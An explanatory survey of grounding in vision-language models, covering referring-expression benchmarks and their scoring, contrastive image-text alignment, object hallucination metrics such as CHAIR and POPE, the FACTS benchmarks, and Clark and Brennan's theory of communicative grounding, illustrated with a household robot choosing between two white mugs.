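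To teach a model this skill, developers write the correct boxes in the model's own format and train it to make those tokens more probable. This loss doesn't measure distance, so a coordinate that is one unit off counts as a wrong token, just like one that is off by hundreds. Yu and colleagues follow this training with reinforcement learning, using a reward based on the boxes themselves. The reward gives a weight of 0.7 to finding all the objects and 0.3 to meeting a strict standard for box placement.

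A model can also predict coordinates without writing them as text. In *LOCUS*, Talha (2026) trained a model to locate objects both ways with the same weights, by writing coordinates as tokens and through a small added network, called a regression head, that predicts all four numbers at once. The head passed slightly more often at the 0.5 mark (90.0% against 89.3%), but the tokens did better at the 0.9 mark (59.1% against 54.9%). Talha attributes this to the head finding the right object more often and the tokens placing its edges more exactly. Finding an object and outlining it are therefore partly separate skills, and Acc@0.5 mostly measures the first.

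To produce masks, *GenSeg-R1* has the vision-language model write a box and two points inside the object, then passes them to SAM 2, a separate model that draws the outline. The vision-language model's output format also lets it answer that nothing in the image fits the description. The basic task doesn't allow that answer because it assumes that every expression has a target.

### Where the expressions come from

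The standard tests are RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, which all use photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. RefCOCO contains 142,210 expressions for 50,000 objects in 19,994 images, according to *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024). Its testA set focuses on people, and its testB set on other objects.

The expressions in RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ come from ReferItGame, a two-player game that Sahar Kazemzadeh and colleagues introduced in 2014. One player saw a photograph with an object marked and described the object. The other saw the photograph without the mark and had to click on the object described. For RefCOCOg, crowd workers wrote descriptions without a live partner, and other workers then checked whether they could find the object from the description.

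The rules for collecting each dataset influenced the language of its expressions. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) illustrates this with descriptions of giraffes. RefCOCO has short phrases that often give a position, such as "giraffe on left". RefCOCO+ forbade location words, so people described appearance, as in "giraffe with lowered head". RefCOCOg has fuller descriptions, such as "an adult giraffe scratching its back with its horn". Dong and colleagues counted an average of 3.6 words per expression in the validation and test sets of RefCOCO and RefCOCO+, and 8.4 in those of RefCOCOg.

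Flickr30k Entities, the usual test for phrase grounding, started from captions people had already written for photographs. Annotators linked the noun phrases in each caption to regions of the photograph. The caption writers were describing a scene and didn't need to single anything out for a partner, so a phrase such as "a man" may fit several people until the rest of the sentence narrows it down. The annotators still decided which region counts as correct, without the writer's help.

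### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Models now do very well by the usual measure. Talha collected published results on the eight validation and test sets of the RefCOCO family. InternVL2.5-78B, from December 2024, has the highest average, at 92.3%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, from early 2025, averages 90.2%, Grounding DINO 87.3%, and MDETR 81.8%.

Papers from September 2026 tend to use a harder measure, the F1 score. F1 combines the share of a system's boxes that are correct with the share of correct boxes that it finds, so it also penalises surplus boxes. Yu and colleagues averaged F1 over a range of IoU marks and then over the three RefCOCO datasets:

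| Model | Kind | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GroundAnything | Specialist | 85.33 |
| GroundAnything-VLM | Specialist | 83.43 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | General-purpose | 80.20 |
| LocateAnything (hybrid mode) | Specialist | 78.06 |
| GPT-6 Astra | General-purpose | 77.81 |
| Kimi-K3 | General-purpose | 72.86 |
| Grounding DINO | Detector | 45.15 |

Yu and colleagues built the top two models and ran many of the comparisons themselves. Still, a model with only 4 billion parameters can beat GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, at this task, so general capability doesn't guarantee that a model will be the best at drawing boxes.

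*GroundingPI* (2026) breaks down scores similar to Astra's 77.81 by IoU mark. On RefCOCO, Kimi-K3 scores 88.46 at the 0.5 mark and 35.78 at the 0.95 mark, and its average across these and the marks in between is 75.12. Much of the loss therefore comes from edges that are slightly off, so Astra's score doesn't mean that it picks the wrong object a fifth of the time. At 0.95, a 100-pixel box must be off by less than 3 pixels to count as correct, and two careful people drawing boxes by hand might not agree that closely.

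Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Grounding DINO averages 87.3% in the published figures that Talha collected, but in *GroundingPI* its F1 at the same 0.5 threshold is between 49 and 58 on the three datasets. The gap probably comes partly from F1's penalty for extra boxes and partly from whether the tested version had trained on RefCOCO.

Training and test data can also overlap, because the three datasets split their images separately. An object in one dataset's test set can appear in another's training set under a different description. Talha found this for 46.9% of the test expressions, and developers commonly train on all three datasets together. On the remaining expressions, the score of Jag, a model trained on all three, fell from 88.2% to 85.1%. Talha's own model, which had trained on none of the test images, also fell, from 90.0% to 88.0%. The remaining expressions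 are therefore harder even for a model that has not seen the test images, so memorisation explains at most part of Jag's drop.

A high RefCOCO score may not carry over to other pictures either. Talha's model started from Qwen3-VL-2B and was trained further only on the RefCOCO family. On a set of images with much smaller targets, its Acc@0.5 was 47.8%, compared with 74.5% for the original Qwen3-VL-2B. The typical target filled 15.6% of the image in the RefCOCO training data but 2.4% in the new set, which is closer to how a mug on the far side of a kitchen would appear.

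### How much of the expression a model needs

Dong and colleagues tested whether high scores depend on understanding the expressions. They replaced every expression with "the one" and asked two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and InternVL-3-14B, for a box. The models still found the target in 35% to 39% of cases on the three RefCOCO datasets. Since "the one" gives no information about the target, the models must have relied on the kinds of objects people tended to describe, such as large or central ones.

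In another test, Dong and colleagues shuffled the words of each expression. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy on RefCOCO fell from 92.7% to 82.8%, so the words were usually enough without their order. This is unsurprising for expressions of three or four words, since a person could do much the same with "left on giraffe".

Dong and colleagues built a harder benchmark, Ref-Adv, to rule out such shortcuts. Each image contains at least two other objects of the target's category, including one that fits part of the description. For most items, GPT-4o picked out a similar pair of objects, listed what distinguishes them, and wrote an expression with just enough detail to identify one of them; people wrote the rest. Three annotators checked each item, and they kept it only if all three found the expression correct and unambiguous. Only 18.7% of the machine-written expressions passed. About a fifth of the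 expressions in Ref-Adv contain a negation, such as "not silver", compared with 1% in RefCOCO.

Scores on Ref-Adv are much lower. On its public subset of 1,142 items, Qwen2.5-VL-72B gets 54.0% at the 0.5 mark. The best single model that Dong and colleagues tested, Qwen3.5-397B from February 2026, gets 68.0%. Sato and colleagues report that Grounding DINO gets 19.7%, which suggests that matching boxes to words is a poor substitute for understanding a longer expression. They reached 69.8% by taking boxes from three models and keeping the region that the most models agreed on. In most of the remaining failures, none of the three had found the target.

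Dong and colleagues say the older tests are easy partly because they lack distractors, meaning other objects of the same category. Their statistics support this only for RefCOCOg, which averages 1.64 distractors per image. RefCOCO averages 3.99, almost the same as Ref-Adv's 4.01. The similarity of the distractors probably matters more than their number.

Ref-Adv still allows some shortcuts. When Dong and colleagues deleted one descriptive detail from each expression, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy on the full benchmark fell from 58.3% to 51.9%. If every detail had been necessary, each deletion would have left at least two objects that fit the expression, and accuracy should have dropped much further.

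### What "alignment" usually means here

In research on vision-language models, "alignment" most often means modality alignment, the matching of image representations to text representations. *Multimodal Grounding for Language Processing* (Beinborn, Botschen and Gurevych, 2018) gives an example of why this is useful. Suppose a researcher represents "cat" by joining a vector learned from pictures to another learned from text. The picture vector may place cats near panthers, while the text vector may place them near dogs. Without alignment, the two vectors belong to separate spaces, so the researcher cannot measure how well a picture of a cat matches the word "dog".

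One remedy is to train a function that maps image vectors into the space of the word vectors. Beinborn and colleagues describe a method in which training makes each image more similar to its matching word and less similar to a randomly chosen word. A typical loss is max(0, m − s(true) + s(random)), where s(true) is the image's similarity to the matching word, s(random) is its similarity to the random word, and m is a margin. The loss is zero once s(true) exceeds s(random) by at least m.

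The contrastive objective behind CLIP compares each image with many captions at once. Training takes a batch of N images with their N captions. An image encoder turns image i into a vector u_i, a text encoder turns caption j into a vector v_j, and both vectors have length 1. The similarity of the two is

s(i, j) = (u_i · v_j) / t

where t is a learned number, called the temperature, that controls how much small differences count. The loss for image i is

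−log [ exp s(i, i) / (exp s(i, 1) + … + exp s(i, N)) ]

The expression in square brackets is the probability the model assigns to the image's own caption among all captions in the batch. A second loss does the same for each caption across all images, and training reduces the average of the two losses.

Suppose an image in a batch of three image-caption pairs has a similarity of 4 to its own caption and of 2 and 1 to the others. Its own caption then gets a probability of about 0.84, and the loss is about 0.17. If all three similarities were equal, the probability would be a third and the loss about 1.10. Training adjusts the encoders to raise the probability of the correct caption, which lowers the loss.

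This objective compares a whole image with a whole caption, so the two vectors can match well even if neither encodes where objects are, such as which side of the table the mug is on. GLIP matches image regions with words in a similar way, which is why it can return boxes.

The objective also doesn't involve a user. If two photographs in a batch both show a white mug, and both captions say so, training still treats each photograph's own caption as right and the other as wrong. Yu and colleagues use "alignment" in a similarly technical sense when they name two of their training stages "vision–language connector alignment" and "coordinate alignment".

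### One correct target

Every expression in a standard referring benchmark is supposed to have exactly one right answer. *Referring Expression Comprehension* says the expression must be unambiguous to distinguish the target from other instances. Sato and colleagues define the target as the object that the expression "uniquely" describes. For Ref-Adv, a harder benchmark, annotators discarded anything ambiguous.

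In *Seeing Isn't Resolving*, Cecchinato, Inadumi and colleagues (2026) define the ambiguous cases that this leaves out. Let R(u, I) be the set of regions in an image I that fit an instruction u. The instruction is unambiguous if R has one member and ambiguous if it has more. In one of their examples, a person tells a robot to "take that mug" when two mugs stand side by side, so R has two members, but the speaker means only one. The standard benchmarks contain only unambiguous instructions, and Cecchinato and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL was much less accurate on ambiguous ones when it didn't have the preceding conversation.

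A perfect score on RefCOCO wouldn't show whether a system works out which object the speaker has in mind or returns any region that fits the words. Only one region fits each expression, so both kinds of system would get the same score. The expressions were collected through ReferItGame, where the player writing a description had to consider what a partner would understand, and the partner's click showed whether the description had worked. People have therefore already made the expression clear before a model sees it.

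Given only "the one" and no description, models pick the target slightly more than a third of the time because they have learned which objects annotators were likely to describe in these photographs. This is narrower than knowledge of what people tend to mean, though it might help a little with a real user, who also mentions some objects more than others. It wouldn't help much in choosing between two white mugs of the same size.

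A more basic limit is that the standard test gives a model only an image and a phrase. Suppose two users at the same table say "the white mug", but one means the empty mug and the other means the one with tea in it. The input is identical in both cases, so a model that always gives the same answer to the same input must be wrong about one of the users. Better localisation can't fix this, because the input doesn't contain the information needed to tell which mug each user means. A fuller request might contain a clue, as "Take the white mug to the sink" does, but the benchmarks don't test whether a model uses it.

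Well-matched representations have the same limit. The similarity s depends on the picture and the words, not on who is speaking. If two mugs look alike, their regions will have nearly the same vectors, and "the white mug" will be about equally close to both.

A model can score low even when it has understood what the speaker meant. A loose box around the right mug can miss a 0.9 overlap threshold and still be accurate enough for a robot's gripper.

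For RefCOCO, Qwen3-VL's developers prompted the model to return every object that matches the description. This makes no difference on RefCOCO, where only one object should match. But if the description is "the white mug" and there are two white mugs on the table, a model that followed the prompt perfectly would return two boxes, and the robot would still have to find out which mug to take.

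## Factual grounding: support in a source or an image

Factual grounding concerns whether an image or another source supports a statement. A vision-language model can draw an accurate box around a mug and still describe the mug wrongly. The usual test of support is entailment, which means that the statement must be true whenever the source is accurate. For example, a company report that lists revenue of £12 million in one year and £9 million in the next entails that revenue fell by a quarter, even if the report doesn't state that fraction. Those figures alone don't entail that the managers were to blame for the fall.

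A statement can lack support in two ways. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls a hallucination in a caption "intrinsic" if the object is definitely not in the image, and "extrinsic" if the image can't confirm that the object exists. If the household robot reports a kettle on a table, but its camera shows no kettle there, the hallucination is intrinsic. If it reports milk in a closed fridge, the hallucination is extrinsic even if there is milk in the fridge, because "hallucination" here means a lack of support in the image.

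Entailment suits documents better than photographs. A photograph contains no sentences, so someone must first decide what it shows, and a strict reader could doubt almost any conclusion drawn from it. Researchers usually rely on what human annotators agree they can see.

### Faithfulness and truth

A statement is faithful if the source supports it and true if it matches the world. Suppose a museum leaflet gives a bridge's opening date as 1932, but the bridge actually opened in 1923. A summary that repeats the leaflet's date is faithful but false, and correcting the date to 1923 would make it true but unfaithful.

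Photographs can mislead in the same way. If one of the white mugs has a brown glaze inside, it may look full of tea from above. A robot that reports tea in it is wrong, even though its camera image supports the report.

Which property matters depends on the task. Someone who wants a summary of a contract needs to know what is in it, whether or not its terms are sensible, while someone who asks when the bridge opened wants the correct year. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) separates factuality relative to a given document or image from factuality relative to general world knowledge.

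### Retrieval and attribution

Many systems find their own sources through retrieval. Software searches a collection of texts for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the language model's input for it to use in its answer. Anikina and colleagues describe an early dialogue system that looked up relevant facts in Wikipedia and Foursquare, a service with information about local places. Newer models can decide when to search. When Cheng and colleagues gave 15 models the same search engine, they averaged between three and five searches per question.

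Having a source doesn't guarantee that the answer follows from it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, cite several studies in which language models gave wrong answers even though the retrieved text contained the right one, particularly when it also contained a lot of irrelevant material. The source may also be wrong. Anikina and colleagues point out that such systems treat the external data as true and give the user and the system no way to correct errors in it together.

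Somebody therefore has to check the answer against the source. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues proposed a standard for this check, called Attributable to Identified Sources, in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). Human annotators first decide whether they can understand what the output claims, and then whether the source supports all of it. The order matters because nobody can check "It opened that year" without knowing what "it" and "that year" refer to. Rashkin and colleagues tried the method on conversational answers, summaries and descriptions of tables.

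### The FACTS benchmarks

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) introduced the first version of FACTS Grounding, a Google DeepMind benchmark that uses language models as judges instead of people. Each item contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that needs a long answer, such as a summary. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the benchmark has 1,719 items, and Gemini 2.0 Flash led the early results with a score of 83.6%.

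Cheng and colleagues published the second version in December 2025. It keeps the same items but uses new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, with new instructions. Each judge decides whether the document or the request supports every claim in the response that needs support. A response with even one unsupported claim counts as inaccurate. The final score is the average of the two judges' results.

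The same publication covers three other tests: questions about images, questions that a model must answer from memory, and questions that it can answer with a search engine. These are the results for seven of the 15 models, as percentages:

| Model | Documents (Grounding v2) | Images | Memory | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 41.0 | 30.7 | 60.0 |
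| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 41.8 | 43.2 | 62.4 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 57.1 | 74.8 |

The judges changed, so the drop in the top document score from 83.6% to 74.2% doesn't mean that models got worse. A comparison within the table is more informative. Gemini 3 Pro gave correct answers much more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro from memory and with search, but it scored about 5 points lower on staying faithful to documents. In the search test, the judge compares each answer with a known correct one, not with the pages the model found, so the test does not itself measure factual grounding.

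The judges on the document test make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 responses. People considered about 79% of the responses grounded. Based on the reported precision and recall, Gemini 2.5 Flash approved 83% of the grounded responses and caught 33 of the 68 ungrounded ones, while GPT-5 approved 73% and caught 46. A judge that approved everything would have agreed with people more often than either model, but it would have caught no ungrounded responses.

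If the two judges made mistakes at the same rate on the benchmark, a model that always gave grounded responses would score only about 78%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% would then be close to the maximum. This estimate is rough because the judges may well be more accurate on some models' responses than on others'.

A model could also score well by writing very little. In one example from Cheng and colleagues, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model answers that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The document fully supports this answer, but the user learns nothing from it. The judges therefore also decide whether each response properly addresses the request, and a response that doesn't counts as inaccurate.

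The image test has about 1,500 questions. Human annotators listed the facts that belong in each answer and marked the essential ones. A judge checks that the response covers the essential facts and doesn't contradict the list, the image or common knowledge. The top score is low, at 46.9%, but it reflects knowledge of the world as well as support from the image. One question, for example, is when a pictured locomotive was introduced, which nobody could tell from the photograph. In an example closer to pure factual grounding, a model's description of a mural covered every essential fact but placed the artist's name on the mural in white letters, when it is below the mural in black.

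### Counting invented objects

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) needs no judge because it counts objects. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) defines two versions:

CHAIR_i = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

Suppose a model describes a photograph as "a cup, a bowl, a spoon and a vase on a dining table", but there is no vase. One of the five named objects is absent, so CHAIR_i is 1/5 = 0.2. CHAIR_s is 1 because the only caption contains a hallucination. If the model then names three objects in a second photograph, all of them present, both scores improve by falling, CHAIR_i to 1/8 = 0.125 and CHAIR_s to 1/2 = 0.5 over the two captions.

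The list of objects in each photograph usually comes from the annotations for COCO, the image collection behind the RefCOCO tests. These annotations cover 80 categories, and software searches the caption for the category names and their synonyms. An invented kettle would not count as an error, because kettles aren't among the 80. CHAIR also ignores colours, numbers and positions, so a caption that put the tea in the wrong mug could still get a perfect score.

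Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that how often a model hallucinates objects depends heavily on the prompt. When they told LLaVA, an early open model, to "Generate a short caption of the image", 32.7% of its captions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 62.7% when they told it to "Provide a brief description of the given image". The second prompt also produced longer captions, averaging 91 words instead of 64, which left more room for mistakes.

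A model can improve its CHAIR score by mentioning fewer objects. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) therefore reports CHAIR together with recall, the share of the annotated objects that the caption mentions. Researchers still use CHAIR despite these problems. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, applies it to detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens.

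### Yes-or-no questions

Li and colleagues proposed an alternative called POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), in which an evaluator asks a model questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The most common version uses 500 COCO photographs with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about absent ones. The evaluator can choose the absent objects at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from those that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph. With this last method, called adversarial sampling, a photograph of a laptop and a keyboard might lead to a question about a mouse.

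Early models answered yes to almost every question. On the random questions, LLaVA did so 95% of the time and was right 54.4% of the time, little better than chance. Its F1 score, the benchmark's main measure, was higher at 68.7%, but a model that always answers yes would get an F1 of 67%, from a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%.

Many of POPE's official answers are wrong. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck them. Of the questions officially answered "yes", 9.3% should have been answered "no" and 13.8% had no clear answer. Of those officially answered "no", 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were unclear. A typical unclear case is whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. After the corrections, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth among 17 models by F1.

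Some apparent hallucinations are therefore mistakes in the benchmark. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that sometimes answers after a single view of the image to save time. Of 234 such answers that POPE counted as wrong, 137 were right by the corrected labels, 41 concerned ambiguous questions, and the rest, fewer than a quarter, were still errors.

Correcting the labels doesn't make the test much harder. Neuhaus and Hein found that many models correctly recognise over 90% of both present and absent objects. The questions also name the object to look for. A model that correctly answers "no" when asked whether a photograph contains a vase might still mention one when describing the same photograph.

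### Why models state things that the image does not show

Li and colleagues found that early models tended to hallucinate common objects. About half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most frequent in COCO. In photographs with a dining table, more than half of the hallucinations were among the ten objects that most often appear with one. Developers had built much of the models' instruction data from COCO, so the models had probably learned which objects are common and which tend to appear together.

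More recent work has found something similar with facts that models have memorised. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B by asking it to count the circles in an altered Audi logo with five overlapping circles. The model's attention weights, which control how much each part of the input contributes to the next token, were high for all five circles. The model still answered "4", which is correct for Audi's real logo but not for the picture.

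Liu and colleagues studied this on a larger scale, using images in which people had marked the evidence needed to answer a question. The deeper layers of several models gave more attention to the evidence than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. They call this "seeing but not believing", and suggest that language patterns can override what is in the picture, partly because developers combine a large language model with a relatively small image encoder. In one example, a model wrongly connected the word "logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two often occur together in its training text. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) also attributes such errors to language patterns, and adds that a model relies less on the image as its answer gets longer.

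Liu and colleagues then used the models' own attention to highlight the important parts of each image, which improved accuracy in four model families without further training. This shows that the attention carries useful information, but "seeing" is too strong a word for it, because a model can attend to a region and still misread it. Highlighting would help in that case too. The Audi example is better evidence that perception was not the problem, because *Vision Language Models are Biased* also reports that image encoders encoded the altered details.

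Language patterns are probably not the only cause. *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning* (2026) lists four others that researchers have proposed: misleading correlations in the training data, errors in the procedure that generates the text, gaps between image and text representations, and poor visual features.

The same habits can produce right answers. In *Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer questions about images and then draw a box around the evidence. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 74.8% of the questions correctly but got only 39.6% of the boxes right. The 7-billion-parameter version answered almost as many questions correctly, 73.1%, and got 64.3% of the boxes right.

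Wu and colleagues treat such mismatches as hallucination. But under the entailment test, a correct answer can be grounded even if the box is wrong. If the plate in a picture is white, the picture supports the answer "white", however the model produced it. A wrong box is still a warning sign, because the model may be relying on what is typical instead of the picture, and such a model will make mistakes when a picture is unusual. The model may also have trouble with the requested format. When Wu and colleagues asked for the box first, the larger model got 75.4% of the boxes right but only 9.6% of the answers.

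### Whether better localisation reduces hallucination

Several developers had claimed, mainly on the basis of yes-or-no questions, that models trained to locate objects invent fewer of them, which seems reasonable. Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024) tested this claim in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* by training models that differed only in whether their data included localisation.

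Geigle and colleagues trained the basic version on captions and yes-or-no questions. They also trained a second version on 640,000 examples that paired referring expressions with bounding boxes. They trained a third on 150,000 captions that included a box for each object, and a fourth on both kinds of localisation data. They repeated the experiment with three language models, Llama-3, Phi-3 and Vicuna, then once more with Vicuna and a different connector.

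They tested the models on COCO and on Objects365, a dataset with 365 object categories that the models had not trained on. Besides POPE, they used a version of CHAIR that matches phrases by meaning instead of exact wording, and FaithScore, in which one model splits a caption into separate claims and another checks each claim against the image.

The training did improve localisation. Vicuna found 61.9% of the targets in RefCOCO after training on referring expressions, and 73.7% after training on both kinds of data. But it hallucinated about as much as before. On Objects365, 12.4% of the objects in the basic version's captions were hallucinated, compared with 12.6% after both kinds of training. The rate fell from 14.5% to 12.5% for Llama-3, and rose from 15.8% to 16.7% for Vicuna with the other connector.

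Geigle and colleagues conclude that neither kind of training consistently improved the POPE results. In their figures, though, training on referring expressions alone raised accuracy on the adversarial questions and lowered it on the random ones for every model and every set of images. The models may simply have become less likely to answer yes, which could happen even if they perceived images no better. That would help when an absent object is a plausible guess, but it would hurt when absent objects are easy to rule out and most errors are failures to detect objects that are present.

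In another test, the models had to write boxes into their captions. This reduced hallucination on Objects365 by up to 2.4 percentage points, but the captions also mentioned fewer of the objects in the image. Some hallucinations still had boxes. In one case, a model invented a woman in a painting and gave her a box. In another, it correctly boxed a rhino but called it an elephant.

Geigle and colleagues used language models of at most about 8 billion parameters and less training data than many developers use. They acknowledge that localisation might help at a larger scale, so their experiments show only that it doesn't automatically reduce hallucination.

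Later results are mixed. *PostAlign* (2025) reports that adding boxes and masks improved a model's results on HaloQuest, a hallucination benchmark, and that using both worked best. But its method also teaches the model to reject negative samples, so localisation may not account for all of the reduction in hallucination. In *Visual Attention Reasoning via Hierarchical Search and Self-Verification* (2025), a reward related to box placement helped less on another hallucination benchmark than letting the model go back and revise its reasoning.

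The type of training seems to matter. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results for a model trained on the three RefCOCO datasets and tested on POPE. Ordinary next-token training made the model less accurate than before, but adding a loss on individual image patches made it more accurate. Learning to write coordinates may leave the rest of a model's behaviour unchanged or even harm it, while training that changes how the model represents each part of an image is more likely to affect what it says about the image.

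Two studies fit this explanation. The *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026) found that training with boxes improved localisation and general perception, and that adding masks, which supervised the model's own representations of each region, improved them further. In *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026), a model wrote boxes as part of its reasoning, and rewarding it for accurate boxes raised its average accuracy across six benchmarks. A similar reward for points had no clear benefit. Both studies measured accuracy, which can improve even if a model still invents objects in longer descriptions.

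A model can also have one of these skills and almost entirely lack the other. *PixFoundation* (2025) describes GLaMM, which is good at marking an object's pixels but almost incapable of answering questions about images. More encouragingly, *GRIT* (2025) found that models paid more attention to the image after writing a bounding box, but the Audi example shows that attention to the right place doesn't guarantee the right answer.

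The best-supported conclusion is that localisation can help if training makes the model's answers depend on the regions it finds. Some developers instead target hallucination directly with preference training. Localisation may be more useful for finding errors after a model has made them. *GAVEL* (2026) tests whether models can explain what is wrong with a caption and mark the relevant part of the image, a task that is still difficult for current models.

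### An accurate description of both mugs

Suppose the user tells the household robot, "Take the white mug to the sink," and the robot replies, "There are two white mugs on the table. The one on the left is empty, and the one on the right has tea in it." The camera image supports the whole reply. CHAIR would count no invented objects, and the robot could correctly answer any yes-or-no question about the mugs. But the user asked the robot to move a mug, and it hasn't moved either one.

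The FACTS Grounding judges would probably reject the reply because it doesn't address the request. Cheng and colleagues had to add a separate check for this, since a response can pass the grounding test without doing what the user asked.

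## Communicative grounding: establishing what a speaker meant

A robot can describe both white mugs accurately and still not know which one the user wants at the sink. To find out, it needs communicative grounding with the user. The best-known account of this process, *Grounding in Communication* by the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991), is about people rather than machines.

### Presentation and acceptance

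In one recorded conversation, a man whom Clark and Brennan call Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies, "have a car?" Alan says "Yeah", and then she answers no. Clark and Brennan argue that Alan's first sentence uttered a question but didn't yet ask Barbara anything, because her reply showed that she hadn't understood him. On the usual view of speech acts, he had asked his question as soon as he finished that sentence.

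They therefore divide each contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker offers an utterance, assuming that he can believe the listener understands it if she gives good enough evidence. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives that evidence, assuming that the speaker will conclude from it that she understands. Either phase can contain smaller contributions. For example, Barbara's "have a car?" is itself a presentation, which Alan accepts by saying "Yeah".

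A listener may fail to notice an utterance, notice it without catching the words, hear the words without understanding them, or understand them. It is easy to mistake hearing for understanding in machines. For example, a perfect transcript displayed by a voice assistant shows only that it heard the words.

Clark and Brennan argue that speakers also look for positive evidence that they have been understood, rather than just assuming it unless somebody objects. A listener may nod, say "uh huh", or just keep paying attention. She may also start a relevant next turn, such as answering a question, which shows how she understood it. In a Marx Brothers film, a woman asks Chico where she can get hold of him, and he replies that he is ticklish. If he had said "uh huh", she wouldn't have discovered the misunderstanding.

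If every utterance needs positive evidence that it was understood, the process seems endless, since "uh huh" is also an utterance that someone might need to acknowledge. Clark and Brennan answer that a relevant next turn provides evidence while moving the conversation forward, and that continued attention provides it without an utterance.

### How much understanding is enough

Understanding is never perfect, so people need some point at which to stop checking. Clark and Brennan call this point the grounding criterion. The speaker and listeners meet it when they mutually believe that the listeners have understood the speaker's meaning well enough for current purposes.

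The threshold therefore depends on what is at stake. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan describes how a man who hates being stood up in public will want strong evidence that the other person has understood when he arranges a meeting. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number they had just heard more than 70% of the time, because a telephone number with one wrong digit is useless. The two parties can also have different thresholds. A father teaching his five-year-old a game may keep checking long after the child thinks he has understood.

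If the robot takes the wrong mug to the sink and leaves it there, correcting the mistake takes one more trip. If it also empties the mug, the user loses the tea, so more checking would be justified even though the command is the same.

People have techniques for agreeing on which object they are talking about. The listener can describe the object another way ("The one by the kettle?") or point to it. The speaker can name the object with a questioning tone, or pause after naming it to see whether the listener has found it. In one of Clark and Brennan's examples, an expert tells a novice who is assembling a pump to take "the spout", describes it, and waits for an "Okay" before saying where it goes.

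These techniques follow from what Clark and Brennan call the principle of least collaborative effort. People try to minimise their combined work, from the start of a contribution until both accept it. A rough phrase followed by a quick correction often takes less work than a perfect description. A user who says "the white mug" when there are two may be expecting the listener to help work out which one she means, rather than being careless. A system that treats every request as complete can't give that help.

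### What the medium changes

The cheapest technique depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan list eight features that a medium may have, and these are their assessments of four media:

| Feature | Face to face | Telephone | Keyboard conference | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence: both share the same surroundings | Yes | No | No | No |
| Visibility: each can see the other | Yes | No | No | No |
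| Audibility: they communicate by speaking | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cotemporality: messages arrive about when they are produced | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Simultaneity: both can send and receive at once | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sequentiality: turns stay in order | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviewability: the recipient can go back to a message | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Revisability: the sender can revise before sending | No | No | No | Yes |

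When a medium lacks one of these features, some techniques become difficult or impossible. Clark and Brennan describe eleven kinds of cost, including those of composing an utterance, delaying and changing speakers. Face to face, a listener can nod with almost no effort and without interrupting, but on a keyboard even "okay" takes a turn and may arrive at the wrong moment. When changing speakers is difficult, people try to do more within each turn.

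A typed conversation with a vision-language model involves many of the same kinds of effort. The user can upload a photograph of the table, but usually can't point at a mug or see from the model's gaze which one it has picked out. A question from the model adds a turn for both of them. The theory therefore predicts longer requests and fewer checks, which are risky when a mistake would be hard to undo. The household robot is in the room, so it can check with less effort, for example by reaching slowly towards one mug and giving the user time to object.

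Chandu and colleagues apply the eight features to language technology, with some changes. Revisability, for example, becomes the ability to return to an earlier utterance and correct what the parties had established. They find that researchers have studied whether a system can see or hear the data much more than they have studied this kind of correction.

### What common ground is

When grounding succeeds, what the speaker meant becomes part of the common ground, which is what the parties to a conversation mutually take for granted. Information doesn't become common ground just because each party has it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred and Barney separately to say that she will be in town tomorrow. Both men know this, but neither knows that the other does. If she instead sends one message addressed to both,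 her visit becomes common ground between them.

*Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002) gives a more exact definition. A proposition is common ground in a group if everyone accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. Accepting a proposition means treating it as true, which a person can do without believing it.

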